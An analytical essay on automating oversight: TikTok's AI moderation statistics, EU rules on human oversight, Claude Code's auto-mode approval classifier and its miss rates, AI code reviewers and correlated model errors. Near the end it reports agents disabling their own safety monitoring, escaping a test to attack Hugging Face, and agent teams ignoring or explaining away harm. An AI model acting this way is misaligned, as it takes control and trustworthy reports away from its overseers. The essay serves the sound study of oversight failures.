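Suppose users upload a million videos and 10,000 of them break the rules. AI is right about 98 per cent of the videos it removes, and moderators are right about 95 per cent of theirs.

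| | Many moderators | Few moderators, slightly better AI | Few moderators, much better AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos AI removes | 7,000 | 7,600 | 9,400 |
| Videos moderators remove | 2,000 | 200 | 200 |
| AI's share of removals | 78% | 97% | 98% |
| Removals that were correct | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful videos that stay up | 1,240 | 2,362 | 598 |

Cutting moderators nearly doubles the number of harmful videos left up in one case and halves it in the other. The percentages a company would usually publish are almost the same in both cases. Total removals differ, but an outsider who sees a lower total cannot tell whether the company missed more harmful videos or users uploaded fewer of them.

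TikTok also reports that it finds over 99 per cent of the videos it removes before any user complains. This figure leaves out harmful videos that TikTok never removes, so it does not measure what share of all harmful videos TikTok catches.

TikTok's worldwide figures changed sharply around the end of 2025, when it completed the London cuts. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* gives the figures for the last quarter of that year, and IT-Online gives those for the next quarter.

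| Worldwide | October to December 2025 | January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 175.3 million | 184.0 million |
| By automated systems | 152.6 million (87%) | 178.0 million (97%) |
| By other means | 22.7 million | 6.0 million |
| Put back after review | 8.4 million (4.8%) | 8.8 million (4.8%) |

The number of videos removed by other means fell by almost three-quarters in three months. AI may have become good enough to catch those videos first, TikTok may have had fewer people looking, or it may have changed how it counts. The share of removed videos that TikTok later restored stayed the same, which is some evidence in its favour, since that share would be expected to rise if AI had started removing far more videos that broke no rules.

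TikTok (2026) offers the share of removed videos that it later restores, under 5 per cent, as data about its accuracy. But TikTok restores a wrongly removed video only if somebody reviews the removal and agrees that it was a mistake. *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes one case. TikTok's automated systems flagged a Full Fact video that encouraged people to think critically for "violent and criminal behaviour". The charity appealed and lost. If Full Fact is right about the video, TikTok would be counting a mistaken removal as a correct one.

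### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

Article 15 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must also break down the accuracy figures by language, which matters because a system may work well in English and badly in Maltese. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) quotes the official reporting instructions, under which platforms report "the accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content".

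Precision and recall measure different failures:

precision = correct removals / all removals

recall = correct removals / all videos that break the rules

In the invented example above, overall recall is 88 per cent with many moderators, 76 per cent with few moderators and slightly better AI, and 94 per cent with few moderators and much better AI. Overall recall would settle the argument, but nobody can calculate it from removed videos alone, because the denominator includes violating videos that are still up. A platform that looked only at its removals would always find a recall of 100 per cent. The instructions also require platforms to explain their method, so readers should be able to spot this mistake if the explanation is good enough.

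TikTok's published accuracy figures are high but hard to compare. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gives an accuracy rate of 99.2 per cent for the first half of 2025. For the second half, Global Dating Insights reports that later checks confirmed 97.6 per cent of automated decisions. The error rate appears to have tripled, from 0.8 to 2.4 per cent, but TikTok had begun to include comments in its removals, and the two rates may not cover the same decisions.

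Even a small error rate affects many people. TikTok removed about 104 million items in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1 per cent of them without human review. If 2.4 per cent of those automated decisions were wrong, TikTok removed about 2.3 million items by mistake.

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the first transparency reports in the EU's common format, which covered the second half of 2025, with 630 million records that eight platforms had sent to a public database of moderation decisions. All eight platforms had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness. TikTok sent nothing to the database on 36 days, and its records typically arrived more than two weeks after the decision. Earlier researchers had found that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive fully automated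 moderation in one of the two sources and none in the other. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) adds that many platforms do not clearly explain how they compile their statistics.

A platform can estimate missed harm by having careful reviewers judge a random sample of what people watch. If they find 50 violations in 10,000 viewings, the true rate is probably between about 36 and 64 per 10,000, which is precise enough to detect a doubling. Meta and YouTube have published estimates of this kind for some types of content. But if a serious harm appears in one viewing in a million, a sample of 10,000 will almost certainly miss it, just as a few years of accident records could not show what a third crew member added.

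### What TikTok showed Parliament

MPs on the House of Commons science committee asked TikTok for its evidence in October 2025. According to LBC, they thought the cuts contradicted what the company had told them about the importance of human moderators. The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, reported that they also asked whether TikTok had assessed the risks to users.

TikTok answered in November that its evidence suggested the changes would make moderation faster and more effective. But it gave the committee neither the data nor a risk assessment, according to Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation* (2025). The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, said the company had "come up empty". TikTok disagreed and pointed to its published removal figures.

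At the hearing in March 2026, Law said that TikTok tests whether such changes lead to better results before it makes them, and that it had shared some of the data with Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator. This is better than no test, and a company may have good reasons to keep details from people who want to evade its systems. But MPs and the public still could not judge the result. Like the pilots' union in 1981, the unions and MPs who doubted the change were arguing about a risk they could not measure.

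Onwurah also asked whether TikTok had more misinformation than a year earlier. Law promised to check, and TikTok (2026) replied in April with the number of videos it had removed.

| Misinformation videos | Last quarter of 2024 | Last quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 1.3 million | 2.8 million |
| Removed within 24 hours | 87.8% | 93.7% |
| Removed before anyone watched | 80.1% | 93% |

The improvement in speed supports TikTok's case, because a false video removed before anyone sees it does no harm. But removals could have doubled either because TikTok got better at finding misinformation or because there was twice as much of it. The letter acknowledged that removals rise and fall for many reasons, but did not say which of these explained the increase.

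On the day of the hearing, police published a report about sexual abusers who were using TikTok's virtual gifts to reward children for what they did on livestreams. Daniel Zeichner, an MP on the committee, asked how the new system had missed something he said a person would have spotted instantly. Law replied that only automation could cope with 100 million videos a day. Neither had evidence about whether human moderators would have caught the abuse. It may have begun before the cuts, and somebody watching a single livestream might not have recognised the pattern either. TikTok already barred under-18s from receiving gifts, so its age checks had probably failed as well. The case does show that serious harm could continue until people outside the company found it.

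### Article 14 and the minimum crew

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has a rule on human oversight that sounds like a minimum crew for AI. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily
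- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its decisions
- stop it safely

A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Unlike a minimum-crew rule, Article 14 generally does not require a set number of overseers. One person could oversee a system that makes ten million decisions a day, provided the oversight suits the risk, and would not have to look at each decision. The exception is AI that uses faces or other physical features to identify people at a distance. In most cases, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

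Article 14 is better than the US workload test for airliners in one respect, because it explicitly covers catching mistakes. But an organisation could satisfy much of it by giving someone a clear screen, a training course and a stop button. None of these guarantees that the person will notice a mistake, especially after hours of watching a system that is nearly always right.

Article 14 was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to as late as December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

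The delay would make little difference to Meta's risk reviews or TikTok's moderators, because neither use is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which covers areas such as hiring, credit, education and policing. The Digital Services Act comes closer to a staffing rule for moderation. When a user formally complains about a decision, qualified staff must supervise the process, and the platform may not settle the complaint by automated means alone. This protects people whose posts a machine wrongly removes much more than it protects people harmed by a video the machine left up, who may not know which video to complain about.

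### More cuts in 2026

TikTok cut safety jobs again in 2026. *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported job losses in Asia and Europe in July. In August, TikTok announced that it would close its Nashville office, with 250 job losses that affected moderation staff (Hutchinson, 2026, *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees*). *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reported that both companies were also cutting moderation in Ireland and Spain while moving some of the work elsewhere.

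TikTok also planned 320 new posts in Dublin, though the office would still lose about 300 jobs overall, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026). It had 64 more moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, which replaced about 2 per cent of those it had lost since October 2024. The moderator count was made before the Dublin redundancies.

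In the second quarter of 2026, automated systems made more than 97 per cent of TikTok's 188 million video removals. Neither TikTok nor Meta seems to have published a comparison of how much harm got through before and after it cut its reviewers.

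## Automated approval and review of AI-written code

Social media companies use AI to check what people post, and software companies increasingly use it to check what other AI systems write. A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and runs commands on a computer to build and test it. It works faster than anyone can read. People have been withdrawing from checking such agents in three stages, which overlap:

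1. A person approves each action before the agent takes it, such as running a command or changing a file.
2. The agent works by itself, and a person reviews the finished change before it goes into the software.
3. Another AI system approves the actions, reviews the finished change, or does both.

Coding agents have no equivalent of an airliner's minimum crew requirement. Even where Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies, it does not require a person to approve each action, so the companies that sell and use the agents mostly decide how much human oversight to keep.

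### Why Anthropic stopped asking users

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users for permission before running commands or modifying files. Users accepted 93 per cent of these requests and tended to stop paying close attention, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By the time of Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the approval rate had reached 97 per cent, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

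An approval rate of 97 per cent doesn't prove that users were careless. If 97 of every 100 requests were harmless, a perfectly attentive person would approve 97 of them, and Anthropic accepts that most requests probably were safe. Its better evidence of carelessness is that users rejected 39 per cent of Claude's plans but only 3 per cent of its individual actions. This suggests that they do think when reviewing one plan for the whole job, and think less when reviewing dozens or hundreds of small actions in a day. The comparison is loose, though, since people may reject a safe plan because they want something else built.

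Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which a second AI model decides whether an action may go ahead. It began as a research preview, and *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, while large companies could still choose whether to adopt it. In October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. Users can switch back, and Anthropic still advises them to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

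Anthropic also had a commercial reason. Business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed changes to software). Some of that difference may be because the keenest users adopted auto mode first.

### How auto mode decides

The system sorts actions in steps:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead. So do edits inside the project's own folder, which the user can inspect later.
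2. A fast filter looks at everything else and answers only "block" or "allow". Anthropic tells it to block if in doubt.
3. If the filter says "block", the model considers the action again, this time reasoning about it, and makes the final decision.
4. After a block, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, bring back manual approval.

Anthropic gives the checking model the user's messages and the agent's commands, but removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead the checker to a bad decision. The flight engineer at Tenerife did hear his captain's reassurance, which could influence his judgment in the same way.

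Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and misses on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter and second look | 0.4% | 17% |

The second look nearly triples the misses, but it greatly reduces needless interruptions. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. The filter alone would stop about nine of the dangerous actions and 850 harmless ones. With the second look, the system would stop about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. Few users would accept 800 extra interruptions to stop one more dangerous action.

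The 17 per cent figure is rough, because with a sample of 52 the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to tidy up a change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who had been checking every action carefully.

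Outsiders have also tested auto mode. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test of 128 deliberately ambiguous situations, in which auto mode missed 81 per cent of the risky actions. That rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, because the testers chose hard cases. But they also found that many risky changes were file edits, which never reached the checking model. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later tested auto mode on synthetic attacks. Auto mode missed 12 per cent of them at first, and 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it.

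### A test with 1,053 people

Before changing the default, Anthropic compared auto mode with people. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

People caught the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6 per cent of the time. Auto mode blocked the same commands 937 times, or 89 per cent. People also got worse as they went on, as Bainbridge's argument about watching for rare events would predict. They blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

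Aviation regulators never had a comparison like this, in which a flight engineer and a machine faced the same faults. The auto mode comparison is strong evidence that auto mode does better than a tired user clicking "approve", but weaker evidence about a person checking their own company's systems, because the testers had nothing of their own to lose. It also doesn't show how well people would do with fewer requests to judge. A user who saw only the five riskiest actions of the day might treat them more like plans than like routine permissions.

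Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. These percentages don't account for how often the system flagged each kind of session. At hypothetical flagging rates of 1 per cent for manual sessions and 3 per cent for auto mode sessions, there would be 63 harmful sessions per 100,000 with manual approval and 72 in auto mode. The result could therefore reverse, as airline accident rates did when analysts changed the measure of exposure. People who chose auto mode may also have been doing different work.

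### Reviewing 45 times as much code

When a person stops approving an AI's actions, the next chance to catch a mistake is in reviewing the finished change. Anthropic's engineers have a lot of code to review. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) covered the filing for the company's stock market listing, published in October 2026. Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on a revised version of the filing. In the third quarter, the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says its engineers increasingly direct Claude and review its work instead of writing code line by line.

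Anthropic's engineers can hardly be reviewing code the way they used to. Suppose an engineer contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 and now contributes 4,500. At 400 lines an hour, reading them all would take more than 11 hours. Engineers must read faster, read selectively or leave some of the reading to machines. Any of these might be sensible, since a mistake in a throwaway test matters less than one in a payment system. But the figures on Anthropic's code output don't measure how many faults get through.

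Other companies have a milder version of the problem. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites data from more than 10,000 developers showing that review time per pull request rose by 91 per cent in teams that used AI heavily. It also cites a study of 806 open-source projects that adopted the coding agent Cursor. Lines added rose by 281 per cent in the first month, but the gain faded after two months. A common response is to have a second AI model review each change.

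### How well AI reviewers catch mistakes

Shen and colleagues tested how well such a review works. They took 90 fixes that coding agents had written for Django, a widely used tool for building websites. All 90 had passed a standard set of tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a further check of the results. Three Claude models then reviewed every fix at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before answering. The reviewers could run the code and write their own tests.

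| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | At high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Even the best setting let through nearly half of the wrong patches. These were hard cases, because the ordinary tests had already removed the obvious failures. It is also debatable whether 32 of the 55 patches were wrong, since the stricter test may check something that the original request did not require. Without those 32, the experiment no longer shows that more effort helps.

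An imperfect reviewer can still be useful. By the researchers' count, about 17 per cent of the Django patches that pass the standard tests are wrong. Averaged across all the settings, the AI reviewers accepted roughly 45 per cent of the wrong patches and rejected roughly 9 per cent of the right ones. At those rates, a reviewer given 1,000 patches that pass the tests would accept about 75 wrong ones and 758 right ones, so the share of wrong patches would fall from 17 per cent to 9 per cent among those accepted. The Opus reviews cost under nine cents each on average, which makes AI review good value as an additional check. The experiment could not show whether it can replace an engineer, because no people reviewed the same patches.

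An AI reviewer's success also depends on the kind of fault. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments, each using five short programs with one planted fault per program. Some faults were textbook mistakes, such as mishandling leap years, while others were wrong only by the conventions of a particular trade. For example, one program scheduled aircraft maintenance only after a part had reached its limits for both flight hours and number of flights, when it should have acted on whichever came first. Detection ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, depending mainly on how much the reviewer had to know that was not in the code. An experienced human colleague may have that knowledge, but a new one would not.

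AI reviewers can also flag problems in code that has none. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), two Claude models received comments from GitHub Copilot, an AI reviewer, on five pull requests without faults. Each model made unnecessary edits in 12 of its 15 runs, and any such edit could introduce a new mistake.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents should replace human reviewers. Its main remedy for missed faults is to use several independent agents and approve a change only if they agree. That works well only if the agents make different mistakes.

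### When two checkers miss the same fault

Suppose that two checkers each miss 10 per cent of faults. If their mistakes are independent, the second misses 10 per cent of what the first missed, so 1 per cent of faults get past both. If they always miss the same faults, 10 per cent get past both and the second checker adds nothing. Between these extremes,

missed by both = m² + κ × m × (1 − m)

where m is the share that each checker misses and κ measures how far their mistakes overlap beyond chance.

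| Overlap (κ) | Faults missed by both |
|---|---|
| 0, independent | 1% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1, identical | 10% |

To find κ, researchers compare how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models are each right 90 per cent of the time, their chance agreement on yes-or-no questions is 82 per cent, as in the earlier example of the two moderators. If they agree on 91 per cent of the questions, κ is 0.5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a refined version of κ that counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the models' confidence.

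They found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike. They also had nine AI judges mark other models' answers without an answer key, and every judge favoured models similar to itself, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a larger Llama model's, although on a multiple-choice version of the test the Llama model scored 51 per cent and the Qwen model 41.

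Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured shared errors on a larger scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They compared pairs drawn from 71 models on one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A business that uses one company's model to check another's may therefore get a less independent check than it expects.

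The 60 per cent figure leaves out questions that only one model got wrong, so it is not a value of κ. It matters for reviewing because a model that would have made the same mistake as the one it is checking is likely to approve that mistake. For this reason, when Kim and colleagues used models as judges, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself.

More recent models show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, worse than the best single model's 90.5 per cent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tries to predict which models will fail together, which could help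 companies choose a reviewing model that differs from the one that wrote the code.

These are mostly exam questions with tempting wrong answers, and faults in code may overlap less, though there is less evidence on code. *CyberDual* (2026) reports that AI reviewers caught 85 to 91 per cent of planted flaws, and that their misses overlapped a lot for one kind of flaw and little for another. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), a large study of public projects, could not measure the overlap because the records rarely show which model wrote or reviewed a change, or whether the change had a fault.

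In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode alone missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 11.0 per cent. People blocked only six of those 116, so having a person check every action as well would have cut the misses to 110, or 10.4 per cent. If people's mistakes had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16, so the commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people too. The 1969 study of third pilots on the 737 had no comparable figure.

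### Teams in which no agent is responsible

Companies also run coding agents in teams, where each agent could in principle catch the others' mistakes. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether they do. A single agent, or a team of one manager agent and eight programmer agents, had to write software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient.

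Both goals together were impossible. The test group had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so even software that treated 27 of the sepsis patients and nobody else would cost

(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient

The agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice, and each missed sepsis case meant a death. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, 3 points. Tests of a model working alone therefore did not predict how a team of the same model would behave.

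The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each group member leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the complete system less often, and when they found harm they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Differences in testing, finding and fixing problems accounted for 84 per cent of the gap in the sepsis task, but the link was much weaker in the news task.

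Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to close the gap. A group chat did not reliably help. Nor did having agents review each other's work, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy combined two measures:

- a written statement of the system's safety requirements, which the manager shared with every agent
- a safety lead, one agent with responsibility for the safety of the whole system and the authority to change any part of it

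This worked on most models in both programming tasks, and similar measures helped with a third kind of task, writing consulting proposals. The result resembles Eastern flight 401, where nobody had the job of watching the altitude. Adding a reviewer gives a team another chance to notice a problem, but someone must also have the job of looking for it and the power to fix it.

The experiment tested only Claude models, and another Claude model used the logs to judge whether agents had shirked responsibility. The safety lead was also an AI agent, so the experiment does not show whether a person in that role would do better or could keep up.

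### Who finds out when the checks fail

Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour and has published a few examples. OpenAI set up a more formal system in September 2026. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes how the company will track, investigate and disclose misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that nobody intended. OpenAI released six reports at the same time. In October it disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

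OpenAI's disclosure framework is voluntary, and the company can keep cases to itself (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). OpenAI says that no industry-wide standard exists for such disclosures. When its staff disagree about whether to publish a case, its safety advisory group considers the case first, followed by management (华尔街见闻, *OpenAI将向美国政府提议设立AI安全报告机制*). The same article reports that OpenAI plans to propose a reporting scheme to the US government. OpenAI promised the framework after Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, revealed an incident that the company had kept quiet about for weeks.

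Outsiders have examined at least one case in depth. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The following month OpenAI published a 37-page report, and two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis on the same day (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026)). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public monitor of AI incidents. An entry such as OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) draws on a news article, so the monitor is a poor way to learn about failures the press has not reported.

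Aviation has the advantage that pilots can report their mistakes in confidence to NASA, which doesn't employ them, and that an airline cannot decide whether the NTSB will investigate a crash. AI companies still largely choose which incidents outsiders may examine.

More reports would not be enough if they omitted who checked the work, as NASA's reports omitted crew size. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* recommends that tools record which models wrote and reviewed a change and whether a person was involved. Without that record, nobody can compare the faults in changes that people reviewed with those in changes that only machines reviewed.
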